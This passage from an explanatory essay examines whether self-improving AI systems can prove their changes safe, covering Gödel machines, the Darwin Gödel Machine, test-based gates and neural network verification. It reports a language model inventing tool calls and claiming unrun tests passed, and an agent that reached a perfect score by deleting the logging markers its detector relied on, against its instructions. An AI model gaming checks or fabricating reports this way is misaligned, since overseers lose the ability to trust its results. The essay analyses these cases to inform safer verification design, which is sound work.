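*Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (Wolfram, 2023) describes a similar trade-off. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to go through essentially all its steps. He argues that such a process can always surprise us, and that the only systematic way to avoid such surprises is to build a system that isn't irreducible, "which means it can't make use of the full power of computation".

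This is right as a claim about avoiding every surprise, and `escape` makes it precise. If every program in a language comes with a proof in $T$ that it finishes, the language cannot express `escape`, so it lacks some of the power of ordinary programming languages. But a designer rarely needs to avoid every surprise. The program `host` from earlier can compute anything a computer can, and we can still prove that it never calls delete.

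Wolfram grants that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" of predictability. His example is a pattern of cells in which the leftmost one stays black. He describes pockets as something scientists and inventors discover. The designer of `host` put one in it on purpose, which is much easier than looking for one in a system somebody else built.

He goes further and doubts that anyone could prove that an AI will never do anything "crazy", for any realistic definition of the word. If "crazy" means erasing a file, `host` is a counterexample. If it covers every effect an answer may have on the world, his doubt is reasonable, but the difficulty then comes as much from the definition and the environment as from the program. *Setting the Demons Loose*, a philosophical reply to claims about irreducibility, makes the related point that irreducibility no longer guarantees that a process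 is unpredictable if we relax our standards for what counts as a prediction.

Gumbau Mezquita uses arithmetic to separate predictable systems from powerful ones. Alfred Tarski showed that a procedure can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. In that setting, every true statement has a proof, so a demand for proof excludes nothing. For whole numbers, the same operations are enough to describe any computation, so no procedure can decide every statement. Gumbau Mezquita therefore calls a system narrow if it stays within the decidable setting and general if it doesn't. But a designer doesn't have to confine the whole system to that setting. The filter that keeps a cat detector's rating between 0 and 1 only has to compare real numbers, and the program that produces the rating can be as general as the designer likes.

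### Safe, trusted and general

The most precise of these claims comes from Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. They consider an AI system that answers questions and may also answer "don't know", and they define three terms:

- The system is *safe* if it never gives a wrong answer.
- It is *trusted* if people accept that it is safe, so that they may use this as an assumption in their proofs.
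- It is an *AGI*, an artificial general intelligence, if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can be all three. One of their tasks is to determine whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it finishes on every input. Let `A` be the AI system, and suppose for now that it always gives an answer and doesn't use chance:

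```
define stubborn():
    if A(text of stubborn) == "well-behaved":
        loop forever
    else:
        return 0
```

If `A` answered "well-behaved", `stubborn` would loop forever and the answer would be wrong. A safe system therefore never gives this answer, so `stubborn` returns 0 and is well-behaved. Anyone who trusts `A` can quickly follow this proof, but `A` can only answer "don't know".

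`stubborn` is no loss in itself, because it does the same as the one-line program `return 0`. Panigrahy and Sharan also give a version that works when `A` uses chance or sometimes never answers. It takes a program `P` and a record of a run:

```
define contradict(P, record):
    if record is a genuine run of A on P that ends in "well-behaved":
        return "Not" followed by the output of P on (P, record)
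    else:
        return 0
```

If `A` is safe, then every program it approves finishes, so `contradict` finishes too. The paper shows that `A` can never approve `contradict`, since `contradict` would then have to return its own output with "Not" in front of it. The argument also proves something stronger. If `A` approves any program `Q`, and `R` is a record of that approval, then `contradict` and `Q` give different outputs on the input `(Q, R)`. So no program that `A` approves computes the same function as `contradict`. This is the same construction as `escape`, with an AI system in place of a proof system.

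Giving up a little accuracy doesn't avoid the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that always finishes and estimates how likely a program is to halt, with an allowed error of up to 25 percentage points. For any such system, some program provably halts with a probability of at least 99 percent, yet the system gives no estimate for it. Turing's advice to permit mistakes therefore helps only if the designer sets no firm limit on how wrong the machine may be in a particular case.

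The problem remains even when a question is decidable. For any number $N$, one can construct a program that does not stop within $N$ steps. Somebody who trusts `A` can prove this in a few lines, but `A` needs almost $N$ steps before it can safely output that answer.

The theorems are correct, but the human's advantage comes entirely from assuming that `A` is safe, a premise that `A` does not have. A person can be put in the same position as `A`. Suppose that a program asks Alice whether it will finish, loops forever if she says yes, and stops otherwise. If Alice is never wrong, she can't say yes, although a friend who trusts her can see that the program will stop. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that human reasoning also has limits and do not claim that it is superior.

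Under their definition of AGI, whether a system qualifies depends on what humans can prove, which in turn depends on whether they trust the system. A safe system could therefore qualify while people are still suspicious of it and stop qualifying once they accept that it is safe, even if its code never changes. This makes the theorem a weak reason to expect a safe and trusted system to be bad at anything people need.

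### Adding the missing assumption

It seems natural to give the system the premise that it lacks. Call the original proof system $T_0$, and let $T_1$ be $T_0$ with one more assumption, that everything $T_0$ proves about programs is true. A successor that uses $T_1$ can prove several things that its predecessor could not:

- `spite` never calls delete. It would do so only if $T_0$ had proved something false.
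- `escape` finishes on every input, because every program on $T_0$'s list really does finish.
- Hutter's $M$ computes the same function as $p^*$, because $T_0$ never proves two programs equivalent when they are not.

The gate can now accept a function that no provable program computed before. But $T_1$ is also a proof system, so it has its own list of programs that provably finish and its own `escape` that is not on the list. Adding the assumption that $T_1$ is sound gives $T_2$, which can prove that this `escape` finishes but has another that it can't, and so on.

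Even after infinitely many steps, the resulting system still has an `escape`. A program can list the assumptions added in $T_1$, $T_2$, $T_3$ and so on, so together they form a single proof system, usually called $T_\omega$. The diagonal argument applies to any sound system whose axioms a program can list, which includes every system a gate could use.

Turing studied such sequences in his 1938 doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, which Copeland also reprints. He found that for any true statement of the form "this program never calls delete", some description of the infinite sequence yields a proof one step beyond the sequence. But the sequence can be described in many ways, and picking one that works takes as much insight as settling the statement directly.

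Patching a set of principles with new axioms will never produce a complete system, and Wolfram concludes that it will never work. But each addition lets the successor prove more, which may be all that a self-improving system needs. New axioms can also shorten proofs that were already possible. Gödel announced in 1936 that in a stronger system some proofs become shorter by more than any computable factor. The delay $c_p$ in Hutter's formula grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so shorter proofs would greatly reduce it.

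Because of the Löbian obstacle, $T_0$ cannot justify the step to $T_1$, so somebody outside the system has to approve it. A designer who already relies on $T_0$ should find this easy to approve, because if $T_0$ proves only true statements, the new assumption is also true. The designer could approve every step in the sequence $T_0, T_1, T_2, \ldots$ in advance, but that is equivalent to choosing $T_\omega$ at the start, and the system would need new permission to go further.

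### Would a system want what it cannot have?

Most of the excluded programs we have seen are not worth having. The gate accepts much simpler programs that do the same things as `spite` and `stubborn`. `escape` and the program that counts Goodstein's steps compute functions that no gate of this kind can approve, but they would need more time than any computer will ever have.

A demand for proof excludes fast methods that depend on unproved conjectures, and this is a real loss. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime. It is always right when it reports that a number is not prime, but the proof that it is right when it reports a prime assumes the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which most mathematicians believe but nobody has proved. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a test that relies on no conjecture and is efficient in theory, but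 it is much slower in practice. A gate that demands proof would reject Miller's test and leave the designer with the slower one.

The designer could add the hypothesis to $T$ as an axiom. This is riskier than adding the assumption that $T$ is sound, because someone who relies on $T$ is already committed to its soundness but not to the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, the gate might approve programs that do not meet their specification. For some tasks, such as finding the factors of a large number, the system can avoid the risk by using the fast method and checking each answer.

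Many improvements that people want are out of reach simply because the only known proofs would be too long to write down. A game of chess cannot go on forever under the current rules, so there are only finitely many possible games. If two engines and a fixed list of opponents don't use chance, the engines' results against those opponents are finished runs, and the gate can verify them all. Whether the new engine does at least as well as the old one against every possible opponent is also a finite question. If the answer is yes, a proof exists, and neither Gödel's theorem nor Rice's rules it out. But a proof that went through all the possibilities would be far too long, and nobody knows a shorter one for engines that play well.

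## Do the self-improving systems built so far prove their changes?

A self-improving system can check a change by proving that it is an improvement or by testing it, as most people would test a new chess engine by having it play a few hundred games against the old one. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the best-known design that requires proof. The self-improving systems that people have since built around language models mostly rely on tests.

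### A machine that waits for a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer with a single life of $T$ steps. Some of its inputs count as rewards, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible before the end. If $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, the utility of the machine's situation at time $t$ is the total reward it can still expect:

$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right].$$

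Two programs share the processor. A solver deals with the environment, and any ordinary learning program will do. A proof searcher looks for provably useful ways to rewrite the software, starting from six groups of axioms:

- how each instruction changes the contents of memory
- which inputs count as rewards, and what computing and acting cost
- what the designer knows about the environment, which may be only that it follows one of a given set of probability distributions
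- the usual rules of arithmetic and probability
- what memory contains at the start, including the full text of both programs
- the utility function $u$

Hutter's algorithm goes through proofs in order of length. Schmidhuber's searcher runs programs that write proofs, because a short program can write a long proof. Such a program can add a line to a proof only by copying in an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording what some part of memory contains at that moment. It also writes a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls `switchprog`. Simplified, the whole machine works like this:

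```
repeat until the end of life:
    run the solver for a while
    run the proof searcher for a while
    if it has proved "running switchprog at time t beats carrying on":
        if there is still time before t:
            wait until t
            run switchprog
```

The theorem must include a time because a rewrite that is worthwhile now may not be worthwhile later. `switchprog` may overwrite the solver, the searcher and even the axioms. It may also replace the utility function, but only if the machine has proved that the replacement is useful according to the old function.

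### What "globally optimal" means here

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that running `switchprog` now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This follows because the machine compares the rewrite with continuing to search, which includes everything the searcher would find later. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110, but the searcher would otherwise find one tomorrow that raises it to 150. Continuing to search is then worth about 150, so running `switchprog` now is worse, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove that it is better.

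If the searcher would never find the better rewrite, continuing to search is worth only 100, and switching to a rewrite worth 110 counts as globally optimal. The theorem therefore compares a rewrite with what the present searcher would later find, not with the best program that exists.

The theorem assumes that the utility function can be written as a formula and that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If a robot's axioms state that its battery lasts 100 hours when it lasts 10, the robot might prove that a long trip is worthwhile and run out of power on the way. Schmidhuber suggests probabilistic axioms for hardware that makes errors, but those probabilities can also be wrong.

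The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite anything. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine ignores any improvement it cannot prove within its limits of time and memory. He answers the objection from Rice's theorem by pointing out that a machine with a limited life deals with a limited number of events, so the infinite domains in Rice's theorem are irrelevant to it. He adds that if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, "then humans cannot do much either." This is wrong, since programmers constantly adopt changes because they worked when somebody tried them.

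### Why useful proofs are hard to find

Some proofs are easy. Schmidhuber imagines an environment that rewards every lever press, and a solver that starts with a very long preparation phase. A short proof shows that it is better to skip the preparation and start pressing. He also expects that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. It is enough to show that the change saves more time than it takes, without calculating the utility of either option.

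For most changes, having to compare the change with continuing to search makes the proof much harder, because the machine must prove a limit on how good the searcher's later discoveries could be. If the rewrite also keeps a proof searcher, the machine must prove that later rewrites will do no harm, and it faces the Löbian obstacle if the new searcher uses the same proof system or a stronger one. Schmidhuber counts it as an advantage that a single proof covers all later rewrites, but covering them also makes the proof hard to find.

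The search is also slow. The initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If the language has 64 instructions and the shortest program that writes a useful proof is 20 instructions long, its share is one part in $64^{20}$, or about $10^{36}$. At a billion steps a second, the machine could need more than $10^{19}$ years to find that proof. In principle the machine could speed up its own searcher, which Hutter's algorithm cannot do, but the original searcher has to find the proof for the first speed-up. Schmidhuber leaves open which theorems a designer should add as axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

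Researchers have tried to build a Gödel machine. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber published *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013) still describes building an actual Gödel machine as ongoing work. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible implementation was out of reach until powerful language-model agents arrived. However, the kind of machine these agents made feasible does not prove its changes.

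### Tests in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proven beneficial on balance. For example, a tool for running tests might seem certain to help a programming agent, but it might confuse the particular language model that has to use it. Their system therefore tries out each change.

Each agent in the system is a Python program built around a language model, which stays fixed. The agent can edit its own program but not the model. One round works as follows:

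1. The system picks a parent from an archive, which at first contains a single simple agent. A high score makes an agent more likely to be picked and many existing children make it less likely, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it fails to run or can no longer edit code, the system discards it.
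4. Otherwise it enters the archive. In the main experiment it then attempts 50 more tasks, and the most promising agents attempt 200 in total.

After 80 rounds, Zhang and colleagues compared the first agent with the best one:

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

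SWE-bench Verified consists of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot has smaller tasks in several languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The best agents had better editing tools, made several attempts at a task, and had a language model choose among the results.

These scores are from 2025, and confidence in one of the tests has since fallen. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure programming ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Both flaws make the absolute scores hard to interpret. The gain from the first agent to the best is more reliable, because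 both used the same language model and faced the same faulty tests.

The Polyglot results show a different weakness. The best agent gained 24 percentage points on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only 16.5 on the full benchmark. Picking the highest scorer out of many agents partly selects for luck on those particular tasks. If 80 equally good agents each attempted 60 tasks, with a 40 percent chance of solving any one, the best score would typically be about 55 percent. Testing the leaders on more tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did for SWE-bench, reduces this error.

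Some of the improvement was clearly real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, which it had never encountered, while the first agent scored 14.2 percent. When the researchers replaced its language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 percent for the first agent using the same model.

The system also benefited from keeping some agents that scored lower than their parents. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent were of this kind, and a gate that accepted only improvements would have rejected both and ended that line of descent. Zhang and colleagues could risk keeping weaker agents because every agent ran in a sandbox with a strict time limit and could not change the archive or the rule for picking parents.

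### The agent that removed the markers

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault in the language model, which sometimes generated false records of tool use. It would write out a command to run some tests and a made-up report that they had all passed, without running any.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2 for avoiding invented calls. One agent scored 1.67 without tampering with the detection. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers, which its instructions forbade. The model still invented tool calls, but the detector found no markers in its text.

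The agent could not see the functions that calculated the score. Zhang and colleagues found that cheating was more common when agents could see them, so hiding them helped but did not prevent this case. Unlike `fickle`, which consults its gate, the agent did not have to consult its own. The markers were part of the measuring system and were in a file the agent was allowed to edit.

The mistake was in the specification, which did not require the markers to be there. Requiring a proof instead of a test would not have caught it. The same agent would have passed a gate that required proof of a perfect score, since the record of the finished run proves that the score was 2.

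### What came after

The successors have changed what the tests measure and which parts of the system can be modified. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. This comes closer to Schmidhuber's idea of utility, because an agent with a low score may still produce descendants that do well. Live-SWE-Agent, also in the survey, rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that in Hyperagents even the procedure that makes the modifications can be edited.

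Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, conclude that practical systems have replaced the Gödel machine's guarantees with statistical approximations. They describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. They also call the original guarantees "uncomputable", which is misleading because the Gödel machine only has to find a proof, not decide whether one exists.

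Formal checks survive in the theorem-proving agent that relies on Lean, but they cover its theorems and not the changes to the agent.

### A guarantee about the measured score

Tests can come with a guarantee too. Moser and colleagues state one in their third theorem, for a search with three limits fixed in advance: the number of proposals $B$, the number of steps $T_E$ for producing each proposal, and the number of steps $T$ for running it.

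```
define bounded_search(current, generator):
    for i from 1 to B:
        run generator for at most T_E steps to get proposal i
        if it produced one, and that scores higher within T steps than current does:
            return it
    return "none"
```

This search always finishes and is sound for the time-limited score. If the generator produces all $B$ proposals in time, the search also returns an improvement whenever there is one among them. The limits can depend on the programs under test, provided that the gate can compute them before it starts.

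No such search exists when running time is unlimited, as the example of programs that consult their own gate showed. The time-limited version avoids this problem because it measures every property it guarantees, so it needs no axioms about the environment, no theory of how the candidate works and no proof search.

The theorem assumes that a program does the same thing whenever it gets the same input, so it does not quite cover the Darwin Gödel Machine. The machine's agents run on language models, which usually vary from run to run, so a higher score on one run is only evidence of a higher average score. Developers can run each agent many times to get a better estimate, but then the guarantee is statistical.

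### Fifty improvements that halve the true score

The guarantee does not extend to the true score. The ten-task example given earlier, in which the two scores moved in opposite directions, belongs to a family that Moser and colleagues construct for any even number of tasks. With 100 tasks, numbered from 0 to 99, where the correct answer is always 1, version $i$ is:

```
define version_i(task):
    if task < i:
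        return 1
    if task < 100 - i:
        idle until the time limit has passed
        return 1
    return 0
```

The measured score counts only the fast correct answers, while the true score counts all the correct ones.

| Version | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 98 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
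| 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The gate approves all fifty updates, and each approval is correct by the measure the gate uses. Something similar could happen to a programming agent that learns to answer easy questions quickly and to give up on hard ones that used to take it hours. Zhang and colleagues do not report this happening, but a test with a strict time limit would not reveal it.

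Moser and colleagues recommend retesting periodically with a larger limit. In this example, a limit slightly longer than the idling time would expose the loss. But a program can idle longer than any limit, so retesting catches only losses that appear within the longest limit that is practical to run. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall when the generator adapts to the retest schedule.

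A proof gate whose specification refers to the time-limited score will approve the same fifty updates, each with a valid proof. It would reject them only if the specification required a proof about the true score.

### Gates that classify and gates that verify

In a March 2026 preprint, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens claims to show a large gap between two kinds of gate for a system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. A classifier gate uses a short list of each change's features to guess whether the change is safe. A verifying gate accepts a change only if it can construct a proof that the change is safe.

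Let $\delta_n$ be the chance that the gate accepts the $n$-th change if it is unsafe, and $a_n$ the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires the $\delta_n$ to add up to a finite total, which limits the risk over the system's whole life, and the $a_n$ to add up to infinity, so that the system never stops changing. For a classifier, he shows that

$$a_n \le C \cdot \delta_n^{\beta},$$

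where $C$ and $\beta$ depend on how much the features of safe and unsafe changes overlap, and $\beta$ is less than 1. If $\delta_n$ falls like $1/n^2$ and $\beta$ is ¾, then $a_n$ must fall at least as fast as a multiple of $1/n^{1.5}$, and the sum of those numbers is finite. A classifier that becomes safer at this rate will therefore eventually stop accepting changes.

He calculates that, out of a million proposals, a classifier can accept about 87 safe changes if the risks may add up to at most 1, compared with about 500,000 for a verifier. The figure of 87 comes from a simple model in which a single feature has a bell-shaped distribution for both safe and unsafe changes, with averages one standard deviation apart. To accept only one unsafe change in a million, the classifier's threshold must be 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average, which is 3.75 above the safe average. Only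 about 87 safe changes in a million reach that threshold.

The result depends heavily on the distance between the averages. At five standard deviations, the same calculation gives the classifier about 600,000. In a companion paper, Scrivens reports measured distances of less than 0.1 in three systems, where a classifier would be almost useless. The verifier's 500,000 is based on the assumption that it can prove half of all safe changes safe.

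He also assumes that the distributions don't change over time, although a system that improves itself might well change them. He assumes that the parameters vary continuously, so the theorems may not hold for networks that store them as whole numbers. The argument that the classifier must eventually stop also requires the risk to fall at least as fast as $1/n^p$ for some $p > 1$. If it falls more slowly, for example as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, a classifier may be able to meet both conditions, although the ceiling for a fixed number of proposals still applies.

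Safe and unsafe changes overlap only because the classifier reduces thousands of parameters to a short list of features. If a change is either safe or unsafe, the two kinds can't overlap when the gate examines every parameter. A verifier avoids the theorem because it uses information that the classifier discards. The theorem is a good argument against judging a program by a rough summary, but not against testing in general. It doesn't apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which changes code but not parameters.

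The simplest verifier that Scrivens proposes uses a safety margin. Suppose the system's behavior is at a distance of 2 from anything forbidden, and moving the parameters by a distance of 1 can shift the behavior by at most 4. Any move shorter than ½ is then safe. He tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 147,456 adjustable parameters. The verifier accepted 35.2 percent of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, but its guarantee holds only if he correctly estimated the bound on how much the behavior can shift. He could prove that bound only for systems with up to 17,408 parameters. His totals also count safe changes, which need not be improvements.

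### Was proof infeasible, or just more expensive?

Zhang and colleagues have a strong case that proving a change useful is impractical. A proof that a new tool makes a programming agent better would need a precise statement of what people will ask the agent to do, and a way to reason about how a language model with billions of parameters will react to the tool. Nobody has either. The Gödel machine requires even more, because the change must also beat everything the machine might find by waiting. But Zhang and colleagues argue this without testing it, and they report no attempt to prove any of the changes.

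Tests were also convenient, because the benchmarks already existed and running them took only computing time. People spent years writing the proofs for seL4. The success of tests in finding better programming agents is therefore weak evidence of how far a serious attempt at proof would have got.

Infeasibility is a poor explanation for leaving narrower claims unproved. "Every tool call leaves a marker in the log" is a claim about a few lines of Python, and it can be proved without knowing anything about the language model. Requiring this proof before accepting a change would have ruled out the agent that deleted the markers, however well it scored. The researchers could also have moved the logging code to a place where the agent could not edit it, which would have been even less work.

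## Does the reply apply to successors that are trained and not written?

A developer can prove that every tool call leaves a marker in the log, because a person wrote the code that adds it. The language model inside the agent was trained instead. Its developers chose an architecture (the layout of the network), a collection of training data and a rule for adjusting the network's parameters. Training then applied the rule to billions of parameters until the outputs were good. The developers can read every parameter, but they have no argument for why the resulting model works.

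The reply to undecidability was that a designer can choose a program that comes with a proof. When training a neural network, the designer instead chooses a search procedure, which keeps whatever network does well on the training data, whether or not anyone can prove anything about that network.

### A single pass always finishes

A neural network consists of nodes arranged in layers. Each node multiplies values from the previous layer by its parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Here is a network with one input, two ReLU nodes and one output:

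```
define tiny(x):
    a = max(0, x)
    b = max(0, -x)
    return a + b
```

`tiny` has no loops, so it takes the same few steps on every input. A large network has more lines of the same kind, so one pass through it always finishes, but a program that keeps calling the network may not.

Questions about all inputs are decidable too. Suppose we want to prove that `tiny` never returns more than 1 when `x` is between -1 and 1. An interval analyzer finds that `a` and `b` are each in [0, 1], so it puts the sum in [0, 2] and returns "unknown". We can still prove the bound by splitting the inputs into two cases. If `x` is positive or 0, then `b` is 0 and the output is `x`, which is at most 1. If `x` is negative, then `a` is 0 and the output is `-x`, which is also at most 1.

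This works for any ReLU network. Once we fix which nodes receive positive inputs, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods quickly find its largest value in a given region. A network with $n$ ReLU nodes has at most $2^n$ combinations of positive and non-positive inputs, so checking them all always gives an answer.

### Why checking is still hard

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks with 300 ReLU nodes each. Such a network has up to $2^{300}$ cases, the same as the number of states of 300 bits of memory. They report that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it is about as hard as the satisfiability problem for Boolean circuits.

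The reason is that ReLU nodes can imitate the gates of such a circuit. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then

$$\text{not } p = 1-p, \qquad p \text{ and } q = \max(0,\ p+q-1), \qquad p \text{ or } q = 1-\max(0,\ 1-p-q).$$

Any circuit can be turned into a network this way, with a few extra nodes to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Deciding whether some input makes the network output 1 is then the satisfiability problem. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is still NP-complete for networks with just one layer.

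Undecidability returns for some idealized networks. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study a version of the transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, that reads a text and accepts or rejects it. If the text can have any length and the arithmetic is exact, no procedure can decide for every such network whether there is a text it accepts. The question becomes decidable if the text's length is limited, or if the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. Even with fixed-size numbers, every method provably takes exponential time on some networks.

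Networks that use the common smooth functions sigmoid and tanh raise another theoretical difficulty. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), verifying them with exact arithmetic is equivalent to a problem that Tarski left open, about statements that involve the exponential function. Nobody knows whether that problem is decidable. However, *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) notes that if a small error is acceptable, determining which outputs such a network can produce is only NP-complete.

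For a network that runs on a real computer and reads inputs of limited length, the obstacle is therefore the amount of computation.

### What the tools have proved

Katz and colleagues studied 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu. Each network takes measurements of two aircraft's positions and courses and recommends whether to turn. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Their method avoids most of the $2^{300}$ cases by splitting on a node only when necessary.

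Since then, an annual competition has measured progress. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report results for seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The table gives some of the results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines interval-like bounds with case splitting. A task counts as settled if the tool proves the property or finds an input that violates it.

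| Networks | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable throughout a range of situations | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives a tiny change to any or all pixels | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives a small change to any or all pixels | 129 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives small changes to chosen pixels | 18 of 18 |

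The ACAS Xu tasks once took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025 three tools settled all of them within a time limit of about two minutes per task.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool settled every task for the largest network, VGGNet16, but only five eighths of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Some VGGNet16 tasks change only a single pixel, while the transformer set leaves out tasks that a simple method could prove.

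The image properties are also much narrower than those for ACAS Xu. Each covers one picture and others almost identical to it, so 18 proofs for VGGNet16 would not rule out a mistake on a different photograph.

Language models are far larger than any of these networks. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as many as the small transformers in the table.

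The competition does include two tiny networks that classify sentences, with about 4,000 parameters each. One is meant to recognize when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point. Each task is to determine whether the network correctly classifies every point in a box drawn around generated rewordings of a sentence. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 tasks, and in 647 of them the network misclassifies at least one point in the box. The proofs for the other 433 don't cover rewordings that fall outside the box, or explain what the language model does.

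The verification tools can be wrong. In one set of 50 tasks, every property is false, but the violations are hard to find. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed these tasks, found all 50 violations. But NeuralSAT reported 12 of the false properties as proved, and CORA reported 18. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring certificates for claimed proofs as a longer-term goal. They also found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently.

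### Training a network to be provable

A designer who cannot choose the parameters can still choose the training rule, and the rule can reward networks that are easy to analyze. One method runs an interval analysis during training and adjusts the parameters so that the worst output in the computed range is acceptable. Training then favors parameters for which even a crude analysis works, much as eBPF programmers rewrite their code until the verifier accepts it.

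The competition includes a tool called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network into an equivalent one for which the same property is harder to prove. α,β-CROWN settled only 171 of the 220 tasks in the Relusplitter group.

Training for provability usually lowers accuracy somewhat. It also requires a precisely stated property, such as "small changes to the pixels do not change the label", so a designer can't train a language model to be provably free of misleading answers without first defining what makes an answer misleading.

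### Turning a network back into code

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest using the network only to discover how to do a task. Other software would then extract what the network has learned, write it as ordinary code and prove that the code meets a specification. The designer would run the code and discard the network.

Suppose a network learns to add binary numbers by reading one pair of digits at a time, starting from the right. It has to remember whether to carry a 1. Inside the network, this memory may be a set of decimal numbers that fall into two clusters. A tool can label the clusters 0 and 1, record how the network moves between them, and look for the simplest formula that fits:

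```
carry = 0
for each pair of digits a, b, from the right:
    total = a + b + carry
    write the remainder of total divided by 2
    carry = 1 if total is at least 2, otherwise 0
write carry
```

We can prove by induction that this program adds numbers of any length correctly. Testing the network on a million sums would not rule out errors on longer numbers.

In 2024 Eric Michaud and colleagues, including Tegmark, built a system called MIPS that extracts Python programs in roughly this way. They tested it on 62 simple tasks that a small network can learn, and it solved 32. GPT-4, which wrote programs for the same tasks directly, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not.

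The extraction doesn't have to be perfect for the result to be safe. If the extracted code differs from the network, it may be less useful, but the proof still holds because it concerns the code that will actually run.

But people could already write programs for tasks like these. People use networks for tasks such as recognizing a cat because nobody knows how to write a program for them. If a network's skill consists of millions of small associations between patterns of pixels and labels, the extracted code might be as long as the list of parameters and no easier to understand. MIPS is therefore weak evidence that extraction would work on a large language model.

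A language model can also write a program directly, and a gate can then require a proof about that program without anyone examining the model. If a self-improving system produces its successors this way, they are written programs even though the model that wrote them was trained, and the original reply applies to them in full.

### Proofs based on how a network works

Supporters of formal proof often say that a good programmer already has an informal argument for why a program works, so formalizing it should take only a few times as much effort. Nobody has such an argument for a trained network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find one by working out which parts of a network do what.

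In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested whether this kind of understanding can shorten proofs. They trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, and proved lower limits on how often the networks were right. One way to prove such a limit is to try every list. This is feasible for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, since there are $64^4$ of them, or about 17 million, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length.

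A shorter proof can follow the network's method. These networks give most weight to the largest number in the list and then copy the number with the most weight. A proof can check these two steps separately by comparing pairs of numbers instead of going through every list.

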